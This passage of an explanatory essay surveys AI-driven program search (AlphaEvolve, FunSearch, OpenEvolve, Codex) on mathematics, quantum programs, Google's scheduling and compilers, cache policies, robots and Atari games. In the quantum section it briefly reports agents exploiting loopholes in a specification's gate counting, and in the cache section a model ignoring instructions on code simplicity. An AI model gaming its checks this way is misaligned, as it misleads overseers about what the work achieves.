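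Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. In ordinary arithmetic, 48 is still the lowest known number of multiplications for a pair of 4×4 matrices. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, Epoch AI lists finding a 47-multiplication scheme as an unsolved problem and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum.

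People have since improved the table, too. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) cuts the additions and other minor operations from 315 to 204. In the new versions, two of the three tables are the same apart from reordering and changes of sign, a pattern that is hard to see in the original. The practical gain is still small. Based on the leading terms of the operation-count formulas, the new scheme overtakes the best version of Strassen's only for matrices with about 24 million rows. Variants that first convert the matrices into another form lower that to about 4,500 rows, not counting the operations needed for the conversion.

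The claim of a first improvement in 56 years also needs a qualification, which a post on the MaplePrimes forum, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, spells out. Shmuel Winograd published a trick in 1968 that already multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The last two products depend only on a row or only on a column, so the method can reuse them. However, the identity needs y₂x₂ to equal x₂y₂, which is true for numbers but not generally for blocks of numbers, so the trick can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues mention this limitation in a footnote. AlphaEvolve's record is for schemes that work on blocks, which are the ones that matter for large matrices.

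Language models now also write long proofs on major open questions directly. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a 111-page preprint, released by OpenAI in November 2026, arguing that the best possible exponent for large matrices is exactly 2.25. A computer has checked part of the proof. Even if the rest holds, the result doesn't settle the 4×4 case. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), its lower bound is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which comes to only 12 for n = 4.

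### From over 50 problems to 67

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, always starting from a simple or random construction. Many of the matched constructions are probably the best possible. The improvements range from modest to very small. In one of Paul Erdős's problems, for example, the record fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

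*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the larger study by Tao and three other mathematicians, covers 67 problems. Some were already solved, which let the mathematicians check whether AlphaEvolve found the known answer. They published their results on everything they tried, including problems they attempted only briefly. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On some problems, AlphaEvolve fell short of the best results in the literature.

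Nearly all the records came from search heuristics, and some of the objects they found are very hard to interpret. One problem is to find how closely a function combined with itself, by an operation called convolution, can resemble a flat block. The score can't exceed 1, and the previous record was 0.889. AlphaEvolve quickly reached 0.896, and other researchers then reached 0.902 with gradient methods. When the four mathematicians using AlphaEvolve let it run for longer, it also adopted gradient methods and reached 0.961. The winning function has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that the researchers found it difficult to plot, and there is no obvious lesson to draw from it.

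A second limit is that AlphaEvolve mostly finds examples. The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The true number could be as high as 868. Lowering that upper bound requires a proof that rules out larger arrangements, and the mathematicians had no way to use AlphaEvolve to find strong bounds of that kind.

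The Kakeya needle problem shows that requiring a readable rule can worsen results. The task is to slide n thin triangles, all pointing in different directions, so that they overlap and cover as little area as possible. The mathematician Uri Keich had a simple rule for placing them. Using search heuristics on one value of n at a time, AlphaEvolve found irregular arrangements with smaller areas than Keich's within one or two hours. The researchers then asked for short, human-readable programs that work for every n. These did worse than Keich's rule on large n, even with hints about what to avoid. AlphaEvolve produced good general programs only when the prompt suggested Keich's rule as a starting point. These programs extended the rule, which requires n to be a power of two, to other values of n.

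Human help mattered throughout the study. On a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a long range, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record by itself, but beat it clearly after the researchers showed it code for a known construction. On another problem, telling AlphaEvolve that a better answer existed was enough for it to find one. Experts in a problem always got better results than non-experts. The mathematicians conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding what current mathematics could have reached with enough time and patience, but probably isn't the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

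### From small cases to a general formula

Several results did more than set a record for one problem size. The clearest example involves Kakeya sets in a finite grid. For a prime number p, the grid consists of all points with three coordinates, each from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find the smallest such set.

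The mathematicians asked for one program that builds a small Kakeya set for any prime, and scored each program by its average performance over many large primes. AlphaEvolve found a rule that depends on which numbers are perfect squares in the wrap-around arithmetic. They gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which produced a proof that the rule works and an exact formula for the number of points:

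p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

The formula covers every prime that is one more than a multiple of four. For p = 5 it gives 53 points out of 125, which matches a list made by hand. The researchers made the same comparison for several primes. They then used AlphaProof, another Google system, to turn the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The numerical gain is slight, because the previous best formula had the same first two terms and only left the rest inexact. The much more valuable result is a theorem about infinitely many primes, which came from a program tested on a limited list of them.

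The same method was harder to complete in four and five dimensions. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, a much-studied family of equations, which explains the awkward error term in the formula. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and without an exact formula the researchers couldn't compare the result with counted sizes, so they checked the proof by hand. The construction was close to one in the literature. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, although the underlying language model may have been trained on it.

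On the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's program used complicated surfaces that Deep Think could hardly analyse. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces and some random choices, and got a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous record. Terence Tao wrote a separate paper on it, and another after studying the output of search heuristics for the arithmetic Kakeya problem. The objects those heuristics found could be interpreted more easily than the heuristics. An expert can therefore sometimes learn from a table too, so the two kinds of program differ in degree.

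Program search can also lead to a general theorem when nobody understands the object it finds. In the theory of computation, researchers often prove that a problem is hard by translating another hard problem into it, using small structures called gadgets. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem because the rest of the argument stays the same. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve found gadgets far more complex than any that people had built. These gadgets led to new theorems on problems such as MAX-k-CUT, which asks how to divide a network into k groups so that as many links as possible run between groups.

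### Davis's objections

In January 2024, before most of these results, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a sceptical review of FunSearch, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. Davis (2024) calls the method "off-the-charts weird". He argues that because the prompt never mentions cap sets, even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have no chance to use its abilities. He concludes that FunSearch's success is not evidence of what a language model knows about mathematics.

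Davis also thinks the method suits only a narrow class of problems, and suspects that the researchers may have reported only the ones that worked. Davis calls the claim that FunSearch will help with "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges" almost baseless, and disputes that the search works because it favours short programs. A program of about 40 lines could in principle find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possible set, but it would be far too slow to finish, so shortness can't be the whole explanation.

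An experiment by the FunSearch researchers partly supports Davis. They replaced the language model with random edits from a hand-written list, and after 1.5 million programs this version had done better than they expected. But it was much slower, needing more than a million programs to get within 800 points of the best possible score, whereas FunSearch's best run was within 468 points after 840 calls to the model. The language model evidently contributes something, even without knowledge of the problem.

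Later work has answered some of these objections. AlphaEvolve's prompts can describe the problem, so the model can now draw on relevant knowledge. The 67-problem study published its failures, which is a good reply to the suspicion of cherry-picking. On practical value, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Schrödinger, a company that makes software for drug discovery, used AlphaEvolve to make its machine-learned models of molecular forces about four times faster to train and run. This is a vendor quoting a customer, but it makes "essentially zero reason" look too strong. Davis's point about the narrow class of problems has held up better, because the search still needs an evaluator that gives graded scores. The mathematicians in the 67-problem study accept a similar limit.

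Davis admired one part of FunSearch, the discovery of the symmetry in admissible sets. The review gives 99.99% of the credit for it to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, one of FunSearch's developers. Davis adds that the discovery depended on code a human could read, which a neural network that found equally good sets would not have provided.

### Quantum programs with proofs attached

All the searches so far relied on running the candidate program. Quantum programs often can't be run, because an ordinary computer can simulate only small or special ones, and no existing quantum computer is large enough for the most interesting ones. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues replaced the test run with a proof.

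A researcher writes a Lean file that states what the program must do and how to count the computation it uses, leaving blanks for the program and the proofs. Teams of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 fill in the blanks. A separate verifier then checks that every proof step is valid and that the original statements are unchanged. Verified programs go into a shared wiki, where other teams can start from the best one. Agents also discuss unproved ideas at scheduled "conferences". Across the three scientific simulations, 61% of the reduction in computation came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki.

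In most of the problems, a program's score is the number of qubits (the quantum version of bits) multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected machines. Lower scores are better.

| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing arcsin, a common subroutine | more than 108 million | 370,000 | more than 290× |
| How hydrogen fuel slows a particle in nuclear fusion | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× |
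| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× |

The agents also improved Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for finding marked items in a list, for cases where it can make several queries at once. Finding all the marked items takes up to 2.57 times fewer rounds, and finding just one takes up to 1.22 times fewer.

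The arcsin figure is the most striking, but it is the weakest evidence for the value of proof. The agents first reduced the cost to 415,000 using only circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. Proofs in Lean then let them use a wider set of operations, which reduced the cost by a further 11%. For the scientific simulations, proof was essential. The researchers were also careful with some comparisons, such as the one for the enzyme, where they first used recent methods to roughly halve the cost of the competing published result and then measured their gain against the improved version.

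The reasons the new programs need less computation are understood, at least in outline. The fusion simulation follows 218 electrons, and it needs more steps when it has to allow for stronger electrical forces. The old circuit allowed for every arrangement of electrons, including impossible ones with many in the same place. The new circuit moves the electrons onto a grid, where it can use the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of physics under which at most two electrons can share a point. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. In the enzyme program, the main reduction comes from combining two ways of storing a choice in qubits, as an earlier paper had suggested.

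No one had to follow all this to trust it, because the researchers reviewed the specification before each run and Lean checked the proofs. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) describes a similar system in which AI agents proved nine quantum algorithms. Once someone has checked the shared framework, people need to review less than 1% of the code behind each one. A proof can therefore guarantee that a program is correct even if nobody understands it, but only in the sense that the program meets its specification. Some agents exploited loopholes in the specification, such as the way it counted one type of gate, and the researchers rewrote it to close them.

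The simulations would still need far more qubits and operations than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely to offer. Part of that need comes from the specifications. To make the comparison with the earlier program fair, Shirobokov and colleagues required the molecule program to be correct on every input, including physically impossible ones, so the agents could not save qubits or operations by ignoring those inputs.

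## Why have engineers deployed searched code in place of a trained network?

By May 2025, all of Google's data centres were using AlphaEvolve's rule for placing computing jobs, which Google had chosen over deep reinforcement learning. The quantum programs can't be deployed until there are machines that can run them.

### Six lines that schedule a data centre

Borg, the system that manages Google's machines, decides where each incoming job will run. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. If jobs use up a machine's memory while half its processors sit idle, no further job can use those processors, and engineers call them stranded. Novikov and colleagues treat job placement as online bin packing in which every item has two sizes.

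For a given job and machine, let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, while also weighing some other objectives.

Suppose a job needs 8 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. Machine A has 16 cores and 64 GB free, so c = m = 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 40 cores and 40 GB free, so c = 0.2, m = 0.8 and the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The job goes to A, leaving exactly enough room for a second identical job. On B, it would have left 32 cores but only 8 GB of memory.

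The two ratios produce this result. Their sum is 2 when the job takes equal shares of processor and memory, and it grows as the shares move apart. More surprisingly, the c + m part lowers the score of any machine that the job would nearly fill, so a third machine with 80 cores and 320 GB free would score −2.2 and beat A. Best fit does the opposite and favours the fullest bin. A reader can work all this out from the formula, but not why it suits Google, which depends on the jobs Google runs. Novikov and colleagues say only that the function is tailored to the company's workloads and capacity. The code is therefore fully readable but perhaps only half interpretable. Its variable names don't help, because it calls c and m "residuals", which suggests what is left over, when they measure what the job takes.

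AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was already using and scored new versions in a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of jobs and machines in Google's data centres. The engineers then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen. It beat the old rule there too, and they deployed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the launch agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources.

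Borg first works out which machines are available and large enough for a job, and the searched function only ranks those. A bad function could therefore have wasted capacity, but it could not have put a job on a machine unable to run it. FunSearch's bin-packing skeleton similarly has its function rank only the bins with enough room for the item.

Novikov and colleagues preferred the code to deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They publish no figures for the neural network, so nobody outside Google can judge how much better the code performed. The other reasons would favour the code even if the two performed equally well. If Borg sends a job to an unexpected machine, for example, an engineer can put two numbers into the formula and see what the rule contributed to the choice. The network was only a candidate for deployment,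 and AlphaEvolve's rule replaced an ordinary heuristic.

### A compiler that already had a neural network

Google trained a neural network to make inlining decisions and used it in one of its compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of that function's code. This usually makes a program longer but can shorten it, for instance when the function has only one caller, because the original is then unnecessary. Size matters for software on phones, such as Chrome on Android, but finding the best set of copies is too hard to do exactly, so compilers use heuristics.

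Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, used AlphaEvolve to write a replacement inlining rule in C++ for LLVM, a widely used compiler. The search started from a rule that never inlined anything. The language model wrote the logic and a separate program tuned the thresholds, which cut the share of unusable candidates from over 65% to 13%. For each candidate, the evaluator rebuilt the compiler, compiled one of Google's internal search applications and measured the size of the result.

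In one version of the experiment, the rule could use only the 38 measurements that the neural network receives as inputs. After a day and a half of searching, the rule made the application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's hand-written heuristic did. In another version, the rule could call any of LLVM's own functions for examining code, and the saving rose to 5.23%. The search was slower at first with these extra options, because the model had to discover which measurements were useful.

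The best rule cut the size of more than ten other Google programs by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. It also stayed slightly ahead of the network on four monthly snapshots of the search application, without retuning. The rule has 143 lines, and a person can explain most of them. It copies functions that have a single caller into that caller, so that both the call and the original function disappear. It also favours functions that only read data, since the compiler can often delete much of their code afterwards.

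This is the clearest case in Google's engineering work of searched code replacing a trained network, with some qualifications. The network was about two years old, and retraining it might well close the gap of 0.27 percentage points. Chen and colleagues present their rule as ready to ship but don't report that it has shipped. LLVM's own heuristic has 2,115 lines, but it balances speed against size, and Chen and colleagues doubt that a searched rule with the same scope would stay as short as theirs.

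Speed was also much harder to improve. Starting from a rule that never inlines, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's heuristic, and one with the newer Gemini 3 Pro got no further than break-even in about a week. The search got ahead, by 0.61%, only when the newer model started from the older one's best rule.

A network does nearly as well, but Chen and colleagues favour searched code mostly because it is easier to maintain. Engineers have to build a neural network into the compiler, then repeat much of the work for each new decision or type of chip. A searched rule is more C++ in a program already written in C++. As with Borg, the surrounding software keeps the rule safe. LLVM checks whether inlining is legal before it consults the rule, so the compiled program is correct whatever the rule decides. That check protects a network's decisions just as well, though,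 and Chen and colleagues say they don't know which conditions favour a search over training a network, since both need the same resource-intensive tests.

### Faster code for running neural networks

Three more results in the AlphaEvolve white paper speed up neural networks or the chips that run them. In each case, the alternative to the new code was earlier code, and the checks depended on what could go wrong.

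Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices. A small program called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip's memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers either searched for a good size again whenever the shapes changed, or spent months writing a heuristic. AlphaEvolve wrote the heuristic in days. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, using half of a collection of matrix shapes from actual users. The engineers kept the other half for testing. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which suggests the kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of that time. The tile size affects only the order of the work, so the heuristic can't make the answers wrong.

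The second result is a change to an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's description in Verilog, the language hardware engineers use, to remove some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the gain was small, because the tools that later turn Verilog into a physical layout found the same saving independently. They still see an advantage in using Verilog, since engineers are more likely to trust a change they can read in their usual notation.

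Readability mattered little in the remaining case. Attention is the central calculation in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that a compiler had generated for attention, which is meant for debugging and which developers don't normally edit. Its edits made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. AlphaEvolve compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

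### When the evaluator is a simulated chip

Google's engineers could time a kernel on a real chip, but nobody can build a new processor for each candidate program. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) therefore ran AlphaEvolve against a simulator. They searched for a better policy for choosing what to discard from a full cache, which is a small, fast memory. In two days, the search found a policy that let a simulated four-core processor complete 5.3% more instructions per cycle than with the best earlier policy on recordings of Google's workloads. On SPEC 2006, an older and heavily studied set of benchmark programs, a gain of 0.9% took 18 days.

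Policy12, an early winner, seemed to beat the previous best by 3% to 4% on SPEC 2006 because the simulator lost some of its writes. The simulator did not support writes that skip the cache, so when the policy made them, it dropped them and left out the work of sending them to main memory. It had a check against this, but the compiler removed the check when the researchers built the fast version they needed for the search.

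Gupta and colleagues also had trouble getting readable code, because the model sometimes ignored instructions to keep its code simple and within the hardware budget. They added a program that counts lines and rejects candidates that are too long, which made the surviving policies much easier to explain. They still had to check by hand that a real chip could implement each policy, and to switch on its mechanisms one at a time to learn which of them helped. *CACHEFORGE* (2026), which describes a similar system, lists the lack of explainability among the limitations of earlier machine-learned cache policies. That system's policies are C++ programs, and it records every change that the search makes to them.

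### Eleven problems for $20 or less each

A company with its own chips and data centres has unusual advantages, but program search has also been tried at a university. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how students at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the open-source program OpenEvolve to eleven problems in computer systems over the summer of 2025. The searches took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20 each, although people spent a few hours to a few days preparing each problem.

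One problem is balancing the load in language models that divide their work among many sub-networks, called experts. Some experts are busier than others, so software has to spread the work evenly across the processors and rebalance it whenever the load shifts. Open-source code from the Chinese company DeepSeek goes through the experts from busiest to least busy, assigns each to the processor with the least work, and takes about 540 milliseconds. An unpublished version from a leading AI company takes 19.6 milliseconds because it assigns the experts in a zigzag. With loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four processors, the first four experts go to processors 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the rest to processors 4, 3, 2 and 1, so each processor has a load of 9.

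OpenEvolve also found the zigzag, and its program took 3.7 milliseconds to reach an equally good balance. Cheng and colleagues think it very unlikely that the language model had seen the unpublished code. However, the zigzag itself is well known, and fantasy sports leagues use it to draft players. The size of the gain is also unclear, because it is fivefold in the paper's text and twofold in its summary table.

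Another searched program decides when to rent spare cloud machines, which cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can become unavailable at any moment. The best published rule rents any available spare machine as soon as a job falls behind schedule, which loses time to repeated restarts. The searched program looks at how long spare machines have lasted recently and waits out unstable periods if the deadline allows. It improved on the published rule's savings by 7% on average.

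Other searches went less well. For ordering database transactions as they arrive, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published method, probably because the paper was in the model's training data. Another search produced a method that compressed a language model's weights to about the same size as the existing method did, but the compressed model was 14.2% worse at predicting text.

Different students had used different settings, so Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran a more careful comparison two months later. They gave three search systems 100 rounds each on ten tasks and repeated every run three times. On the cloud-rental problem, with both language models they tried, OpenEvolve's average result was now worse than the published rule. Another system, GEPA, beat the rule by 6%. The load balancer improved further, to 13 times the speed of the company's version.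 On eight of the ten tasks, the best average result beat the human baseline. That is a strong record for at most $30 a task, but one impressive run is weak evidence of how well the next will do.

In the first paper, Cheng and colleagues describe where they expect the method to work. Like the FunSearch researchers, they want tests that take little compute and one small piece of code to change, such as a scheduler or a load balancer. Protocols that keep many machines in agreement are a poor fit because their logic is spread across the whole system. A test must also be able to show that two versions do the same job. This is easy for a load balancer, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary database queries always return the same results. They expect program search to be less effective on problems that an existing exact solver can handle directly.

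The Berkeley group reports that it could readily understand every program in its case studies. However, almost all the algorithms it compared them with were written by people. The results are therefore good evidence that searched code can beat hand-written code at small, well-defined decisions, but little evidence of how it compares with trained networks.

### Replacing a network or improving one

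The same distinction matters for Google DeepMind's May 2026 report on AlphaEvolve's first year, which lists successes from many fields together. In a large share of them, the product is a better neural network.

| Application | Reported gain | Where a neural network comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Google's compiler work | software takes up nearly 9% less storage | code probably replaced one |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less extra writing to storage | none in the task |
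| FM Logistic's routes | 10.4% more efficient | none in the task |
| DeepConsensus, which corrects DNA-sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | code improved it |
| Power-grid planning | workable answers up from 14% to over 88% | code improved it |
| Predicting natural disasters | 5% more accurate | code improved it |
| Klarna's transformer | training twice as fast | code improved it |

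Only the compiler entry looks like a replacement for a trained network. The report credits AlphaEvolve with "insights" for new compiler strategies, and this is presumably the same work as Magellan, because the reported figure is very close to Magellan's 8.79%. For Spanner, AlphaEvolve refined existing heuristics that decide when to merge and rewrite stored data. The routing rule improved on FM Logistic's already heavily optimised solution and saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If both reported figures for the rule describe the same routes, those routes total around 145,000 kilometres a year, about what one busy long-distance lorry covers. All of these results come from a company that sells AlphaEvolve, and few of the entries name a baseline that an outsider could check.

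In the DNA case, the sequencing company PacBio gets more accurate data from its instruments, which could help researchers find mutations that cause disease. But DeepConsensus is still a neural network, and its ability to spot errors is stored in its weights.

The power-grid result is the largest improvement on the list, and it shows why the two kinds of success are easy to confuse. Grid operators must set each generator's output to meet demand without overloading any line. A neural network proposes the settings, and compute-heavy extra steps repair any proposal that breaks the physical limits. AlphaEvolve's changes made workable proposals about six times as common. Kohli and Vahdat, in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, describe the benefit to power grids as a potential that Google has demonstrated in simulations. Even if operators adopt the system,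 the network will still choose the settings, and they won't be able to learn from AlphaEvolve's code why it sets a particular generator to half power.

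## Can code written by a model control robots and play games as well as a trained network?

In the power-grid case, a neural network still made the decisions and code only improved the network. For robots and games, researchers have tried to have code make the decisions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes. Deep reinforcement learning produces a policy that is a neural network, while a code policy is an ordinary program.

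### Robot code that still needs networks to see

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a list of functions that a robot can run and some example commands with the code that carries them out. When a person typed a new command, the model wrote new code for it. One command was to move a red block to the right, five centimetres at a time, while it was to the left of a blue bowl. The model wrote a loop that looks up both positions, moves the block five centimetres and checks again.

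A programmer can read that loop and change the five to a ten. But the loop depends on two functions that the model did not write. To find an object, the real robots ran a neural network, MDETR or ViLD, that locates named things in a camera image. To move the block, they called a ready-made pick-and-place routine, which could itself contain a trained network. So the logic of the task is in code, but the robot's vision is still in network weights. Liang and colleagues also had no evaluator to improve the code over many rounds, so this was not program search, and the language model had to write new code for every command.

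"Code as Policies" compared model-written code with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, in simulated tasks with coloured blocks and bowls. The figures are success rates.

| Tasks | CLIPort | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar instructions and objects | 79% | 97% |
| Exact placement, familiar instructions and objects | 97% | 89% |
| Several steps, new objects or places | 37% | 98% |
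| Exact placement, new objects or places | 0% | 73% |
| Several steps, new instructions too | 0% | 80% |
| Exact placement, new instructions too | 0% | 62% |

The network won only on tasks that needed precision and were of a kind it had trained on. The comparison is uneven, though. The language model had a single worked example of each task, but it had already trained on billions of lines of code, and it was given a ready-made pick-and-place function that covers a good part of what CLIPort had to learn.

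*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such ready-made functions contribute. It tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, with functions at several levels. At the highest level, one call handles a whole step. At the lowest, the model has to combine separate calls that outline an object in the image, choose a grasp and calculate the robot's joint angles. Success fell steadily as the functions became more basic. Seven of the researchers also wrote and debugged programs with the same functions, and these programs succeeded 88.5% of the time. No model matched that rate on its first attempt.

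An agent that could check the result, try again and reuse its own helper functions matched or beat the researchers' programs on four of the seven tasks. However, it consults several language models while the robot is working, so it is further from producing code that can run without a model. Fu and colleagues also compared it with π0.5, a network trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. When objects swapped places, the agent succeeded in about 20% of trials and the network in about 25%. When the instruction named a different object, the agent succeeded in about 16% and the network in less than 1%.

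Even the most basic functions in CaP-X contain neural networks. SAM 3 outlines objects and Molmo 2 points to them. *MobiAgent* (2026) reports that on a mobile robot, a third network suggests how to grip, and that CaP-X fails most often at gripping. In ten trials, the CaP-X robot reached a radio every time but grasped it only twice. *MobiAgent* describes a rival system, so its choice of tasks may not favour CaP-X.

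Coding agents have improved since then. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) lists several newer results, including a controller that an agent using Claude Fable wrote without any demonstrations. The controller solves Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a four-legged robot on its own and was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team on the tasks the teams had finished. The success of coding agents still depends on how much the functions they call do for them. Some of the newest robot skills are also stored in a network's weights again. In ENPIRE, for example, coding agents reach 99% success on delicate tasks by training policies.

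### Breakout, one rule at a time

Code without any neural network has gone further in video games. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a project by Jiayi Weng, who maintains EnvPool, software that runs games for reinforcement learning. Weng wanted an automatic player for routine tests that needed less computation than a neural network. When asked only for a strategy that solves Breakout, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote a mediocre one. Weng then asked it to keep up a full cycle of work: try the controls, write a player, play full games, log the scores, watch the videos, find and fix what went wrong, and simplify the code. This is program search led by a single agent, with the game's score as the evaluator.

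In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Codex found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours on the screen, then searched the 128 bytes of the console's memory for values that changed as they moved. After that, the program could read their positions directly from memory.

The first good version scored 387. It predicted where the ball would reach the paddle's height, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and moved the paddle there. For example, if a wall is at position 150 and the straight path would end at 180, the ball will come back to 120. This version almost never missed, but the ball settled into a repeating route that hit no new bricks. Codex found this in the video and the log of the last few dozen steps.

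To reach 507, Codex added a rule for breaking the loop. After 1,024 steps without scoring, the player aims the paddle off-centre, by 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 each way, changing the offset every 256 steps. The ball then bounces differently and leaves its route.

The next problem was a fast, low ball. The paddle moved too far ahead of it, towards the calculated landing point, and drifted out of position. Codex made the paddle aim for where the ball would be three steps later, and the score rose to 839.

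The last 25 points took more care. Breakout has two walls of bricks, worth 432 points each, and near the end of the second the loop-breaking rule was pulling the paddle away from balls it needed to hit. Codex made the off-centre aim fade as the ball approaches. In simplified form:

```
offset = 0
if steps_since_last_point >= 1024:
    offset = [12, -12, 6, -6][phase]
if score >= 432:
    offset = offset * min(steps_to_paddle / 8, 1)
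target = landing_point + offset
```

A 12-pixel offset shrinks to 6 when the ball is four steps away and to zero on contact. Codex also added a two-pixel correction because the paddle responds one step late. The program then scored the maximum, 864, in all three games.

A network trained on screen images cannot read the console's memory, so Codex replaced the memory-reading code with code that finds the same objects by colour. This image-only player reached a score of 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng points out that Codex had already worked out the strategy with the memory version, so the result does not show that code can learn Breakout from images in 14,504 steps.

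### From Breakout to 57 games

One success could be luck, so Weng ran the same process on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Codex made three attempts at each game from screen images and three from the game's memory, 342 in all, with no human help. It was instructed not to use neural networks or read the games' source code. Weng compared the results with those of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method from 2017. The table gives the median score across the games, on a scale where 1 is a human player's score.

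| Player | After about 1 million steps | After about 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Code, from screen images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Code, from memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, two implementations | clearly lower | 0.88 and 0.92 |

Code learns faster at the start, and PPO overtakes it later. Weng also reports a median of 1.18 for the code, but that figure takes the best of six attempts at each game, which inflates it. Taking the better kind of input for each game gives 0.83, between the 0.80 and 0.98 of the two PPO versions. Results varied widely between games. The code did relatively well at Asterix, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis, while PPO was much stronger at Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. PPO is also an ordinary baseline, and better networks have been trained on Atari.

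The step counts favour the code in two ways. PPO starts from random weights and has to learn that a ball bounces, whereas GPT-5.4 was surely trained on text about these games. The counts also include only steps in the game and, as Weng acknowledges, leave out the computing that Codex used to read logs, watch videos and write code.

The same caution applies to *Code to Control* (2026), which reports finding a Pong-playing program after 7 calls to a language model and 25,312 game steps, compared with 20 million steps for the best PPO run. The program does not have to interpret the screen, because separate software turns each image into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The finished program picks a move in 11 millionths of a second, about seven times as fast as the PPO network. A language model that chooses each move itself takes 1.29 seconds, which is too slow to keep up with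 the ball.

The screen in a first-person shooting game is harder to interpret than the one in Pong. For VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom, Weng's program receives the screen image and a few public numbers such as health and ammunition. It finds enemies and supplies by looking for connected patches of certain colours. It attacks when it sees a monster, looks for supplies when it is running low, and otherwise explores. Codex's early versions used the map and special rules for particular starting positions, but Weng had these removed. The final program averaged 557 points over ten games and scored at least 440 in each. This shows that code can play the game from images, but Weng gives no network's score on the same test, so it is unclear whether the program plays as well as a trained network. The program depends on Doom's simple graphics, and Weng cannot imagine code without a neural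 network recognising the photographs in ImageNet.

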